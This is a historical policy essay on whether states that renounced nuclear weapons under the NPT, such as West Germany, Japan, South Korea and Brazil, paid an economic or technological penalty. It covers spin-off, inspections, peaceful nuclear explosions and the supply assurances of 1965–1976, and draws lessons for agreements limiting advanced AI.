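# The economic record of states without nuclear weapons, and what it implies for AI agreements

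## What the treaty asks states to give up, and what would count as an economic penalty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the agreement in which most of the world's governments promise not to build nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Diplomats usually describe the treaty as having three pillars: preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, disarmament, and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Four of the nine states that have nuclear weapons today are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Membership* (2015).

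Some of the states that gave up nuclear weapons are among the great economic successes of the last century. Japan, West Germany and South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and Brazil in 1998, and many people believe they lost little growth or technology by doing so. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the treaty as a precedent for agreements under which some states would forgo the most capable AI systems. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, drew lessons for AI from the treaty in the magazine Asterisk. If states without nuclear weapons lost little, states without the most capable AI might lose little too. Whether that follows depends on what the first group gave up and what counts as an economic penalty.

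### Two classes of state

Article IX of the treaty, published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Because the date is fixed, a state cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by testing a bomb later.

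Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from handing nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. They gave up little by agreeing to this. Goldschmidt, in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, a 1980 account by the chairman of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), observed that the nuclear powers had nearly always behaved this way already.

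Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Those last words extend the ban to devices for peaceful nuclear explosions, which are blasts meant for civil engineering, such as digging a canal. American and Soviet negotiators had agreed by the end of 1966 that no technical test could tell a peaceful device from a bomb.

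Under Article III, the same states accept IAEA accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to explosives. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. The five have no such duty. Every party, including the five, also agrees to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards. Another paragraph requires inspectors to avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of the parties, which suggests that governments were already considering the treaty's economic costs.

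The next three articles offer something in return. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article V promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, carried out for them at low charge. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline. Goldschmidt thought the nuclear powers had stripped this last promise of any binding force. The complaint persists, and *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers worked together at the May 2026 review conference to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft outcome.

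Article X also lets a party leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Iranian members of parliament were debating that step in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A state that joins therefore does not permanently give up the possibility of building a bomb, especially if it keeps a large civil nuclear industry. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, counts about two dozen countries that retain some ability to build one as a hedge.

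### What a state might lose, and what it might save

People who argue about the cost of the treaty tend to conflate the weapon, related civil technology, and the by-products of military research. These should be considered separately, because a state can lose one and keep the others.

Nuclear weapons bring security and prestige, and going without them affects the economy only indirectly, for instance if a government buys more tanks and aircraft to compensate. A nuclear umbrella, which is a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend a state that has no nuclear weapons, can provide much of the missing security. When West Germany joined the treaty, it declared its understanding that NATO would continue to ensure the country's security. The declarations are reproduced in *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), from IALANA, an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear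 arms. The umbrella makes the cost of forgoing the bomb harder to measure, since a protected state that did well without one may have done so partly because its ally was paying for one.

The treaty legally requires states to give up little civil technology. Goldschmidt summarized it as forbidding nuclear explosions and allowing everything else. That includes the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mining through enrichment and reactor use to reprocessing. Enrichment and reprocessing are sensitive because both can produce bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material by enriching the uranium further. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb, from spent fuel. A non-nuclear-weapon state may do both under safeguards. The only civil use of nuclear technology it legally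 gives up is the peaceful explosion, which turned out to be worth very little. The United States stopped its civil tests in 1973, and Article V has had no practical effect.

In practice the loss could be larger than the law implies. Inspectors enter the plants of a firm in a state without nuclear weapons, but need not enter those of its rivals in the nuclear-weapon states. Exporters can also refuse to sell what the treaty permits a state to own. After India's explosion of 1974, the main suppliers drew up common rules for sensitive exports. Robichaud's Asterisk essay attributes the increase in the expense and time needed to build a bomb more to those rules than to the treaty's wording. The rules could also restrict buyers with no interest in bombs.

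Spin-off is civil technology or know-how gained from military research. The drafters addressed it in the preamble, which affirms that any "technological by-products" of weapons work should be available to all parties for peaceful purposes. This is hard to achieve because, although a government can publish a reactor design or a table of measurements, the engineers' experience stays with them and their employers. Spin-off is also the hardest of these losses to measure, since it could appear in computing or materials as easily as in reactors. Most of the industrialised states feared some handicap of this kind during the negotiations, and West Germany, Japan and Italy made equality in civil nuclear work their condition for joining.

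States that forgo nuclear weapons also make some savings to set against these losses. An arsenal costs money and occupies scientists who could be doing other work. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan accepted that his people might "eat grass or leaves" to get the bomb. A weapons programme can also bring punishment. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. An ally of the United States also risked losing American protection, which Washington offered on the understanding that the ally would forgo nuclear weapons.

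Sanctions are a real economic cost to a state that builds a bomb, but other governments impose them, partly to make the treaty hold. A state may therefore lose little economically by joining the treaty, either because the bomb was never worth much to its economy or because its neighbours and trading partners would have made building one expensive. The economic record can look the same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone designing a new agreement, because in the second case someone has to keep imposing the penalties.

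### The penalty is a gap between two histories

The economic penalty here means the gap between a state's actual income or technology and what it would have had if it had kept the option it gave up. That alternative outcome is a counterfactual, so it cannot be observed. The penalty is negative if giving up the option saves the state more than it loses.

Observed growth rates cannot show whether renunciation made a country richer or poorer, because that depends on how fast it would have grown with its nuclear option intact. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country joins the treaty with an income per head of 100 and grows by 6 per cent a year for twenty years, reaching about 321. Over the same period a richer, nuclear-armed country grows by 2 per cent a year, which would raise an income of 100 to only 149. The first country may still have lost income by joining. If it would have grown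 by 6.3 per cent a year had it kept its nuclear option, because military contracts would have trained engineers whom its civil industries later hired, its income would have reached 339. The penalty in year twenty is then about 18 points, or 5.5 per cent of the income it could have had. If an arsenal would instead have drained its laboratories and budget and held growth to 5.7 per cent, its income would have reached 303, and renunciation left it almost 6 per cent richer.

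The comparison with the nuclear-armed country mostly reflects catch-up growth, the faster growth of a poorer economy as it adopts methods already used in richer ones. Japan and South Korea could catch up for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

Fast growth still limits how large the penalty can have been. If renunciation had deprived the invented country of half its potential income, the country would have grown by 9.7 per cent a year for two decades had it kept the nuclear option, which hardly any economy has done. A strong growth record therefore makes an enormous penalty implausible, but it is close to useless for detecting one of a few per cent. National income can also hide a severe loss in one industry, which is a reason to look at reactors and fuel plants separately.

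The size of the penalty also depends on which alternative history is used for comparison, and people who say that the holdouts "paid little" rarely specify one. West Germany had already renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in October 1954, as its government pointed out when it signed the NPT, and that pledge would still have bound it outside the treaty. Compared with staying out, signing mainly added inspections and closed off other routes to a weapon. Signing may even have been a net gain. Goldschmidt reports that the West German government took Article IV to cancel older limits on its plutonium production and uranium enrichment. The penalty for being a state without nuclear weapons is a broader question, which requires a comparison with a nuclear-armed West Germany facing a Soviet government that Goldschmidt describes as obsessed with preventing exactly that.

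### Four states and their dates

Most parties gave up little by promising not to build a bomb, because they had no realistic prospect of one. Tunisia's government admitted as much during the negotiations, according to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes. The informative cases are states that had the industry to build a weapon, or a fair chance of acquiring that industry. In February 1963 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a list of eight countries that might have the bomb within ten years. The list included West Germany and Japan but not South Korea or Brazil.

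The dates below come from the Dutch government's treaty database (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*) and match those from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A government that signs a treaty commits not to undermine it, and becomes a full party by ratifying it. A state that joins after the treaty is in force does so by accession.

| State | Signed | Became a party | Nuclear umbrella |
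|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 28 November 1969 | 2 May 1975 (ratified) | Yes, United States through NATO |
| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 (ratified) | Yes, United States |
| South Korea | 1 July 1968 | 23 April 1975 (ratified) | Yes, United States |
| Brazil | Did not sign | 18 September 1998 (acceded) | No |

The umbrella states have kept their protection. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2018), a yearly survey of nuclear policy, counted 31 states that base their security on nuclear weapons without owning any. Germany, Japan and South Korea are among them, but Brazil is not.

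The long gaps between signature and ratification suggest that the decision was difficult. South Korea signed on the first possible day but waited almost seven years to ratify. Goldschmidt writes that long parliamentary debates in West Germany and Japan focused on freedom in civil nuclear work and the fear of a commercial handicap.

Brazil does not belong with the other three, because it did not join the treaty until 1998. It abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and it had a weapons programme for part of the next three decades. Its economic record before 1998 therefore cannot show that membership cost little. If anything, those years belong on the other side of the comparison, as a case of a state that kept the option of building nuclear weapons and had no ally's nuclear umbrella.

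### Three questions

The growth record, the nuclear industries of the states that joined the treaty, and later estimates of what a weapons programme costs or returns all bear on whether the penalty was small. They share a weakness, which is that someone has to estimate what would have happened if a state had made the opposite choice about nuclear weapons.

The economic penalty could have been small without governments having counted on that when they agreed to the treaty. In 1968 they could only act on the penalty they expected, and some expected to lose a good deal from the ban on peaceful explosions, which in the end cost them almost nothing. The treaty also may not have begun as a bargain. NuclearPolicy101 traces it to the Irish foreign minister Frank Aiken, who argued from 1958 that stopping the spread of the bomb would make every state safer and that nobody needed compensation for it.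 On that view, a government might accept a noticeable economic loss and still be better off. Talk of compensation grew after 1961, when Sweden proposed asking governments on what conditions they would forgo nuclear weapons. Sixty-two replied, and most wanted their neighbours to forgo them too, a demand about security rather than income. By 1965, however, the negotiators assumed that states were giving up a right and should get something in return.

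The nuclear bargain banned states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives but allowed them nuclear power. In an Asterisk essay, Robichaud doubts that AI can be divided so cleanly, since people who worry about AI safety are as concerned about civilian systems as about military ones. AI may also prove to be a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy, as electricity is. A state that stopped building the most capable models could still use models that others build and control. How much it lost would then depend on the terms its suppliers offered and whether they kept to them.

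## 1965 to 1968: the fear of falling behind in technology

While negotiators were still drafting the treaty, industrial states without nuclear weapons said they feared it would put them at a technological disadvantage. Talks began in Geneva in 1965, in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee chaired jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union. The fiercest argument broke out in Bonn, the West German capital, in early 1967, when Washington and Moscow seemed close to agreeing on a text. The American embassy there thought "raging" was not too strong a word for the debate.

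On 1 March 1967, Thomas Hughes, the director of the State Department's intelligence bureau, sent the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, a memo listing the complaints, *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes 1967). Some came from politicians who supported the treaty. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, told the West German parliament on 3 February that the treaty must not widen the existing "technological gap" between the nuclear powers and everyone else. He also wanted it to give other states a share of the know-how that the nuclear powers had gained from military work. Two weeks later Helmut Schmidt, who led the Social Democrats in parliament, supported the treaty in principle, provided that industrial states that joined did not lose the benefits of nuclear research and stayed free to compete in civil and commercial nuclear business. The former chancellor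 Ludwig Erhard and Fritz Berg, president of the Federation of German Industry, had similar worries.

These people feared that West German firms would miss out on spin-offs from weapons research, that inspectors would leak industrial secrets, that the Soviet Union would use accusations of cheating to obstruct civil research, and that West Germany would lose access to peaceful nuclear explosions. Some of these fears were much better founded than others.

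### Spin-off from weapons work

A government that builds an arsenal pays for reactors, enrichment plants and trained staff, which can give its civilian firms a head start over competitors whose governments paid for none of these. American nuclear firms, for example, benefited from the US Navy's work on submarine engines, which led to the pressurised-water reactor, now the most common type of power reactor.

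The treaty forbids neither submarine reactors nor the fuel cycle, so the example is a weaker argument against it than it looks. In May 1968 the political scientist Richard Rosecrance warned the State Department that a party could lawfully stockpile bomb material and develop nuclear propulsion for warships, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents. Rosecrance saw these as loopholes, but they also show how much technology the treaty left open. A state certainly gives up the experience of designing and testing the explosive itself. That knowledge is narrower, though some of it can still reach civil industry. For instance, weapons designers were important early customers for very fast computers.

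West Germany was also already forgoing that experience under its 1954 pledge. Signing could add to the loss mainly by making the abstention permanent, or by leaving the nuclear powers with less reason to share what they knew. Brandt seems to have recognised this, since the speech was about an existing gap growing wider.

West German scientists disagreed about how much damage to expect. Karl Wirtz, a specialist in reactor technology, told the cabinet's defence council in February 1967 that the lack of spin-off would not harm West German research on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Hughes heard that this reassured most of the ministers present. On 21 February the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the Christian Democrats in parliament that the draft treaty would harm the country's industry and scientific research.

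The two statements are compatible. Wirtz was talking about spin-off and its effect on civil nuclear research, and Weizsäcker about the whole treaty, including inspections and anything else that might handicap a West German firm. Hughes gave no figures and neither man's reasoning, so it is hard to say who had the better case. On spin-off alone, Wirtz's view fits better with how little the treaty prohibits. The ministers' relief suggests that they had been worried about the technology and were not merely using it as an excuse. Nobody in the debate seems to have had an estimate of what spin-off was worth, and attempts to measure it came decades later.

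Australian officials also feared that the treaty would freeze their nuclear industry in a "primitive state", according to the National Security Archive. West Germany, Japan and Italy had a commercial motive for demanding equal treatment in civil nuclear energy, according to Goldschmidt. They already faced discrimination in having no weapons, and they feared that further restrictions would hamper them in competition with the victors of the Second World War, who faced none.

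Goldschmidt partly explains their insistence by how the bargain had changed. During the 1950s and early 1960s, states had usually accepted limits on their nuclear work in return for help, such as a reactor or fuel. The treaty asked them to accept much broader limits in return for something that was itself a concession on their part. The most advanced states therefore demanded complete freedom at every stage of the industry, from the uranium mine to the power station, while the least advanced asked for a promise of assistance. All of them wanted a share of any civil benefits from military research.

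### Inspectors, competitors and Soviet accusations

An inspector who checks that no uranium has gone missing may also learn how a plant works. Several West German members of parliament and various scientists warned that inspectors from communist countries would use their visits for industrial espionage. British diplomats also found officials in Bonn, Brussels, The Hague, Luxembourg, Paris and Rome who feared that inspectors from the nuclear-weapon states would spy for commercial reasons, according to the archive's summary of *German Views on Non-Proliferation* (Thomson 1966), a British Foreign Office memo. Because the nuclear-weapon states were exempt from inspection, only the other states risked losing secrets this way.

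Western officials replied that a government could veto any inspector and that the procedures did not permit industrial espionage. The veto was a reasonable answer to the fear that an inspector might be a Soviet agent, but it was less useful against commercial spying, because a country that rejected inspectors from all its competitors would have looked as if it had something to hide.

How much inspectors could learn depended on what they needed to see. William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, told Soviet negotiators in August 1967 that nuclear material was what mattered, because bombs are made from it. An inspector who measures the uranium entering and leaving a plant does not necessarily have to study the machinery in between. The Soviet side wanted the rules to cover "facilities" as well, and its compromise draft of 1 September did so. Japan's delegate in Geneva objected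 that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules, and that the Soviet wording might allow Moscow to demand inspection of every plant. Japan thought the treaty needed only to say that safeguards would check the flow of materials. These exchanges, recorded in an internal history of the negotiations that the State Department released in 2018, suggest that the espionage risk was real but that careful drafting could reduce it. The governments concerned won concessions on inspection before they ratified.

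Inspections could also put a country at a disadvantage without anyone stealing a secret. Roberto Gaja, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, worried about France, which had nuclear weapons and did not intend to sign the treaty. France was then subject to the safeguards of Euratom, the atomic energy organisation of the European Community. Gaja argued that if France escaped those safeguards while its neighbours accepted inspection under the treaty, investors might prefer to build nuclear plants in France. An American official, John Leddy, doubted that investment would move for this reason. Neither man seems to have offered evidence. The effect would depend on how much inspections cost a firm compared with the other factors in where it builds a plant.

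Werner Marx, a defence expert in the Christian Democratic party, had a more political fear, that the Soviet Union might claim West German civil projects were secretly aimed at building a bomb and use the claim to obstruct research and industry. Even if inspectors eventually rejected a false accusation, it could stall a project or make a foreign supplier hesitate in the meantime.

However, the Soviet Union could make the same accusation against a West Germany that stayed outside the treaty. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister and one of the treaty's most determined opponents, feared that signing would give Moscow grounds for permanent intervention in German affairs. Rusk answered him in July 1968 that West Germany would still face accusations if it refused to sign, some of them from Western governments. Inspection would at least give Bonn independent evidence to answer with. Marx's fear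 was therefore a better argument for clear rules about who could judge compliance than for refusing to join.

### Second-class status

Hughes did not believe that technology was the main reason for West German hostility. He judged the economic objections specific and compelling, at least to the people who made them, but thought the most deeply felt objections were political and military. Many West Germans suspected that the two superpowers had secretly made a deal. They also disliked the idea that their country would rank below Britain and France for ever. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, said that West Germany had accepted the existing inequalities in the hope that they were temporary, and that the treaty would make them formal and permanent. Others wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force, or of nuclear-armed missiles to shoot down incoming missiles. The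 embassy in Bonn suspected that some critics did not want to rule out a German bomb, and Hughes agreed, although none of these critics had called for a programme to build one.

Other officials reached similar conclusions. Malin (1967), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a State Department background paper from April, traced all of the German difficulties to "one basic unspoken consideration", which was West Germany's reluctance to renounce atomic military power for all time without some prospect that the Soviet Union would relax its opposition to German reunification. In the British memo of October 1966, Thomson reported a conversation in which the head of the German foreign ministry's planning staff set two conditions for accepting a treaty, neither of them related to industry. One concerned joint nuclear defence, and the other East Germany and the choice of governments to hold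 the treaty's documents.

By 8 April Hughes had become more suspicious. *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967) argued that Bonn might now be trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame. On this reading, the complaints about spin-off, espionage and peaceful explosions were meant to obstruct the treaty, and West German diplomats raised a new difficulty whenever Washington dealt with an old one. Hughes admitted that there was no direct evidence of such a decision and that some of the technical points were "partially legitimate".

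American officials had a reason to see the complaints as pretexts, since they wanted the treaty and the complaints were slowing it down. But the March memo also contains evidence that the economic objections mattered more than Hughes allowed. It cites an embassy estimate that, as of 21 February, no more than 70 of about 500 deputies in parliament would vote against the treaty even if the text improved. Concern about status may have angered these committed opponents. According to the embassy, most Social Democrats thought opposition was useless because the country would have to sign anyway. The remaining Social Democrats and most of the Christian Democrats, whose votes were still in play, hoped for assurances that the treaty would not damage West Germany's position as an industrial power.

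The two concerns also overlapped. To many people in Bonn, being a second-class power partly meant having second-class industries. Italian officials complained that giving up nuclear weapons for good meant permanent second-class status, while their colleague Gaja worried about investment moving to France. The documents do not show how much of the opposition each concern accounted for.

West German leaders seem to have expected some economic penalty and wanted protection against it, but proof that there would be no penalty probably would not have satisfied the treaty's strongest opponents. Hughes nevertheless predicted in March that Bonn would sign, and the reasons given were also not economic. Refusal would have hurt the country's moral image and its attempts to improve relations with Eastern Europe.

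### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Goldschmidt notes that the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions was the first to bar most of the world's states from a peaceful use of nuclear fission. It came while the two superpowers were spending heavily on the technology and giving it enormous publicity. Mohamed Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the ban. Shaker was an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the Geneva negotiations.

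Engineers considered two kinds of explosion. A device close to the surface would leave a crater, and a row of craters could make a canal or a harbour. A device deep underground would break up rock without breaking the surface, which might release trapped natural gas or create a cavity for storing it. Nuclear explosives were expected to be much cheaper than conventional ones. In 1964 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a projected price of about $600,000 for a two-megaton explosion, excluding safety studies, site preparation, transport and placing the device. The same force in conventional explosive would have cost about $200 million. The nuclear device was also far smaller. One equal to 25,000 tons of TNT could fit down a hole less than a metre wide, while the TNT itself would have needed a chamber 30 metres across.

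Brandt told parliament that a ban would probably do considerable harm to the civil nuclear industries of states without weapons. Brazil went much further. On 4 July 1967 its delegate in Geneva, Azeredo da Silveira, said that giving up the technology would mean accepting "an irreversible status of inferiority and dependence", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Tenth Meeting* (1967). He gave two answers to the United States' suggestion that other countries could renounce this one technology and still enjoy its benefits, because the nuclear powers would carry out explosions for them.

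One argument was that a country that did not develop nuclear explosives would miss a wide range of scientific advances with uses in several industries. As evidence, Azeredo da Silveira pointed to the American programme, Plowshare, in which private companies were working with the government. The reasoning was that businesses were unlikely to take part if they saw nothing to gain.

The other answer was that if only the nuclear powers could make the devices, a developing country would depend on their goodwill for its canals and ports, and political will changes. Azeredo da Silveira observed that what had been true in 1945 or 1962 was no longer true in 1967, and asked why a state should exchange a permanent commitment for vague assurances. Brazil could imagine giving up the technology only if every country did and a single international organisation had the authority to make nuclear explosives.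 This objection would have applied to any valuable technology, whereas the argument about lost industries depended on nuclear explosions proving useful.

Mexico agreed that developing countries could not forgo nuclear explosions for very large engineering works, but it was willing to let others supply them. At another session of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Sweden's delegate welcomed the American and Soviet proposals for such a service as a valuable starting point. The drafters tried to make the offer generous, and an April 1967 version left research and development out of the charge so that customers would pay less than the full cost. Mexico then did much of the work of turning the promise into Article V.

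India was not satisfied, and in March its government told the Indian Parliament (1967) that a treaty must not impede the growth of peaceful nuclear science in developing countries. In July Parliament heard the broader complaint that the nuclear powers already had a monopoly of weapons and now wanted one in research. In Geneva, India's delegate compared the draft to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority and prohibit national research and development. The comparison, recorded by the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, was an exaggeration, because the draft prohibited explosives but left civil energy research free. Indian officials dismissed the offer of an explosion service as "atomic apartheid", according to *NPT@50*, a study from the Indian defence institute IDSA. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission,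 told an American official in 1968 that either all nations should be free to design and make the explosive devices or none should.

As in Bonn, the technological argument was mixed with concerns about security and domestic politics. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, told the Canadian high commissioner that with China and Pakistan so close, India had no alternative but to keep open the option of nuclear weapons. American officials thought that Brazil's foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, was using peaceful explosions to win support at home. Still, Brazilian diplomats kept raising development. In Washington in May 1968, one said that Brazil's National Security Council did not want a technological freeze lasting 25 years, the treaty's initial term.

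Rusk replied to Magalhães Pinto during the same visit that an explosive able to move a mountain could hardly be different from one able to remove a city. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave a more practical reason to doubt that Brazil would lose much. He said the United States had spent billions of dollars and still had no satisfactory device, according to the State Department history. Seaborg was arguing for the treaty, but the admission was awkward for him as head of the programme.

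Seaborg's admission turned out to be more accurate than the technology's publicity. American engineers gave up on canals and turned to underground explosions to release gas. Private companies paid 84 per cent of the cost of one of these experiments, so Azeredo da Silveira was right that business was interested. But the programme's budget fell from $13.7 million in 1970 to $1 million by 1977. Shaker reports that conventional methods had proved preferable for economic, environmental and political reasons. Scientists and diplomats discussed the explosion service promised in Article V at a long series of international meetings in the 1970s, but in 1980 Goldschmidt called the article a dead letter.

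Goldschmidt instead attributes the technology's decline to non-proliferation, calling it the first civilian victim of that cause, at least in the West. After India described the device it exploded in 1974 as peaceful, Western governments had good reason to stop promoting peaceful nuclear explosions. If politics ended a technology that would otherwise have been profitable, the states that gave it up may have lost more than the record shows. But American civil testing had stopped the year before India's explosion, which counts against non-proliferation as the main explanation. Plans to dig canals with nuclear explosions had also faced a legal obstacle since the test ban treaty of 1963, which prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. That is hard to avoid when the purpose is to throw earth into the air.

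The Soviet Union continued its peaceful nuclear explosions, which provide the best evidence of what the technology could do. It reported using them to put out a fire at a gas well, increase the output of an oil field and make a cavity for storing gas. Perhaps seven of its 27 nuclear tests in 1978 were for peaceful purposes. These uses were specialised and fell far short of the transformation of poor countries that Brazil had feared missing. Britain was equally free to develop the technology but never tried.

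## 1967 to 1976: the assurances and supply threats that brought the holdouts in

Governments that feared a technological handicap spent the next several years trying to reduce it. They won a promise of civil nuclear cooperation in the treaty, and later an inspection system that their industries could accept. Even so, Italy, South Korea and Japan ratified only after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and Canada and the United States began to hint, or say outright, that countries outside the treaty might lose access to reactors and fuel.

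### Article IV

In May 1967 William Foster told Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, that the treaty would specify a right to peaceful nuclear energy because several countries had asked for one. Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* describes the meeting from declassified Japanese documents. Such a right makes it harder for others to object to a country's reactors, but it does not oblige anyone to supply them. In September Mexico's delegation in Geneva therefore proposed adding that all parties would have the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information, and that those able to help would have "the duty to contribute". The American mission there cabled the proposal to the State Department.

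The American and Soviet negotiators, Adrian Fisher and Alexei Roshchin, reworked the Mexican proposals until both governments could accept them, mainly to build support for the treaty, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a study of the negotiating record. The final text changed the duty to an undertaking to "co-operate in contributing" to peaceful uses, and it expanded the exchange of information to include equipment and materials. Washington tried to prevent further Mexican amendments when the treaty reached the UN General Assembly in 1968, but the National Security Archive describes those efforts as partly unsuccessful.

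Article IV left each supplier free to decide what to sell, to whom and at what price. It also gave members no exclusive advantage. In August 1967 Japanese officials proposed banning nuclear exports to countries outside the treaty, because countries would otherwise have less reason to join. The final treaty instead lets suppliers sell to outsiders as long as safeguards cover the material, so in the early years a country could stay out and keep buying.

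### The American and British inspection offers

Japan planned to build many commercial reactors and fuel plants in the 1970s, and its nuclear firms were anxious about inspectors. In October 1967 an industry committee concluded that inspections must be impartial, must not disturb civil work and must not vary from one inspector to the next. When Japanese and American experts met in Tokyo at the start of November, the Japanese complained that the IAEA's existing rules did not always protect industrial secrets, but the Americans saw no difficulty.

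A month later President Lyndon Johnson tried to answer the complaint that only states without weapons would have to admit inspectors. He said the United States was not asking anyone to accept safeguards "that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA apply the treaty's safeguards, once they were in force, to all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer on 4 December.

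Hansard (1967), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows Lord Carrington objecting in the House of Lords that the government was excluding the only activities anyone would want to exclude, and so was "not doing very much". The minister, Lord Shackleton, conceded in reply that the offer was no protection against a nuclear power making weapons, but he thought the real issue was that inspectors might pick up commercial information. The exclusion mattered less for that concern, because a British civil plant open to inspection would run the same commercial risk as a West German one and bear some of the same expense.

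Hibbs (2013) reports in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* that all five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary agreements with the IAEA, but that inspections under them have been extremely limited. The agency has little reason to spend money checking that a country with a nuclear arsenal is not secretly making a bomb. After 1993 it calculated that covering all civil nuclear activities in the five states would cost more than twice its yearly safeguards budget. The offers therefore did little to equalise the inspection burden on competing firms. They were more useful as an answer to the complaint about discrimination, and Japanese officials later cited them as progress towards equality.

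### Euratom and the model agreement

Euratom already inspected its members' civil plants, and the members wanted to keep that arrangement. The Soviet Union would not accept a group of Western allies inspecting one another, and Foster told Miki that Washington did not regard Euratom's safeguards as truly international either. The disagreement was one reason the American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 left Article III, on safeguards, blank.

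The finished article, which the International Peace Institute (2010) reprints, requires non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". This compromise allowed Euratom's members to negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectors, while the IAEA checked the results.

The treaty left open how intrusive the checks would be, and IAEA members settled this in a model safeguards agreement in 1971. Under the model, each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and the agency verifies them. Routine inspections concentrate on agreed points in a plant where material can be measured. This was close to what Japan had wanted in 1967, when its delegate argued for following the flow of materials. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal paper,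 described the model as fully reflecting Japan's position. The seven Euratom members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the IAEA on this basis in April 1973.

Japan insisted on the same treatment as Euratom. At a meeting in Tokyo in March 1968, Japanese officials told their West German counterparts that Euratom's inspections were less strict than the IAEA's, which the Germans denied. If the Japanese were right, West German manufacturers would have faced less strict inspections than Japanese ones. In November 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan by the same methods and to the same extent as the Euratom countries, provided that Japan set up its own system for accounting for nuclear material.

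The model agreement was probably worth more to the holdouts than Article IV or the American and British inspection offers, because it changed what inspectors would do in the holdouts' own plants. The value of Article IV depended on what suppliers chose to sell, and the value of the offers depended on how often the IAEA chose to visit American and British reactors.

### West Germany's early estimate of the cost of refusing

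During these negotiations, the consequences of refusing to join did not look serious. In late August 1968, after Soviet forces had crushed the Prague Spring, the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, asked the foreign office what would happen if the country did not sign. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the disarmament commissioner, replied that the negative consequences would be "objectively low", though the atmosphere would suffer more. He expected some annoyance among American Democrats and little else. Grewe, at NATO, thought the treaty's failure would benefit the alliance, although there would be a severe test if West Germany caused it.

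Both men opposed the treaty and had reason to minimise the cost of rejecting it. Otto Hauber, a foreign office specialist, told a superior that he could not reconcile his own political evaluation with the ambassadors' views. But the supporters' case was also mainly diplomatic. Brandt argued in July 1968 that the credibility of West Germany's policy of easing tensions with the Soviet bloc depended on joining. Neither side appears to have expected suppliers to cut off reactors or fuel, judging by the Wilson Center's guide to these documents, *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*.

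In February 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered the American government not to pressure other countries to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany signed that November, after an election made Willy Brandt chancellor. Its parliament approved ratification in February 1974, three months before India's nuclear test.

### The Japanese table of August 1974

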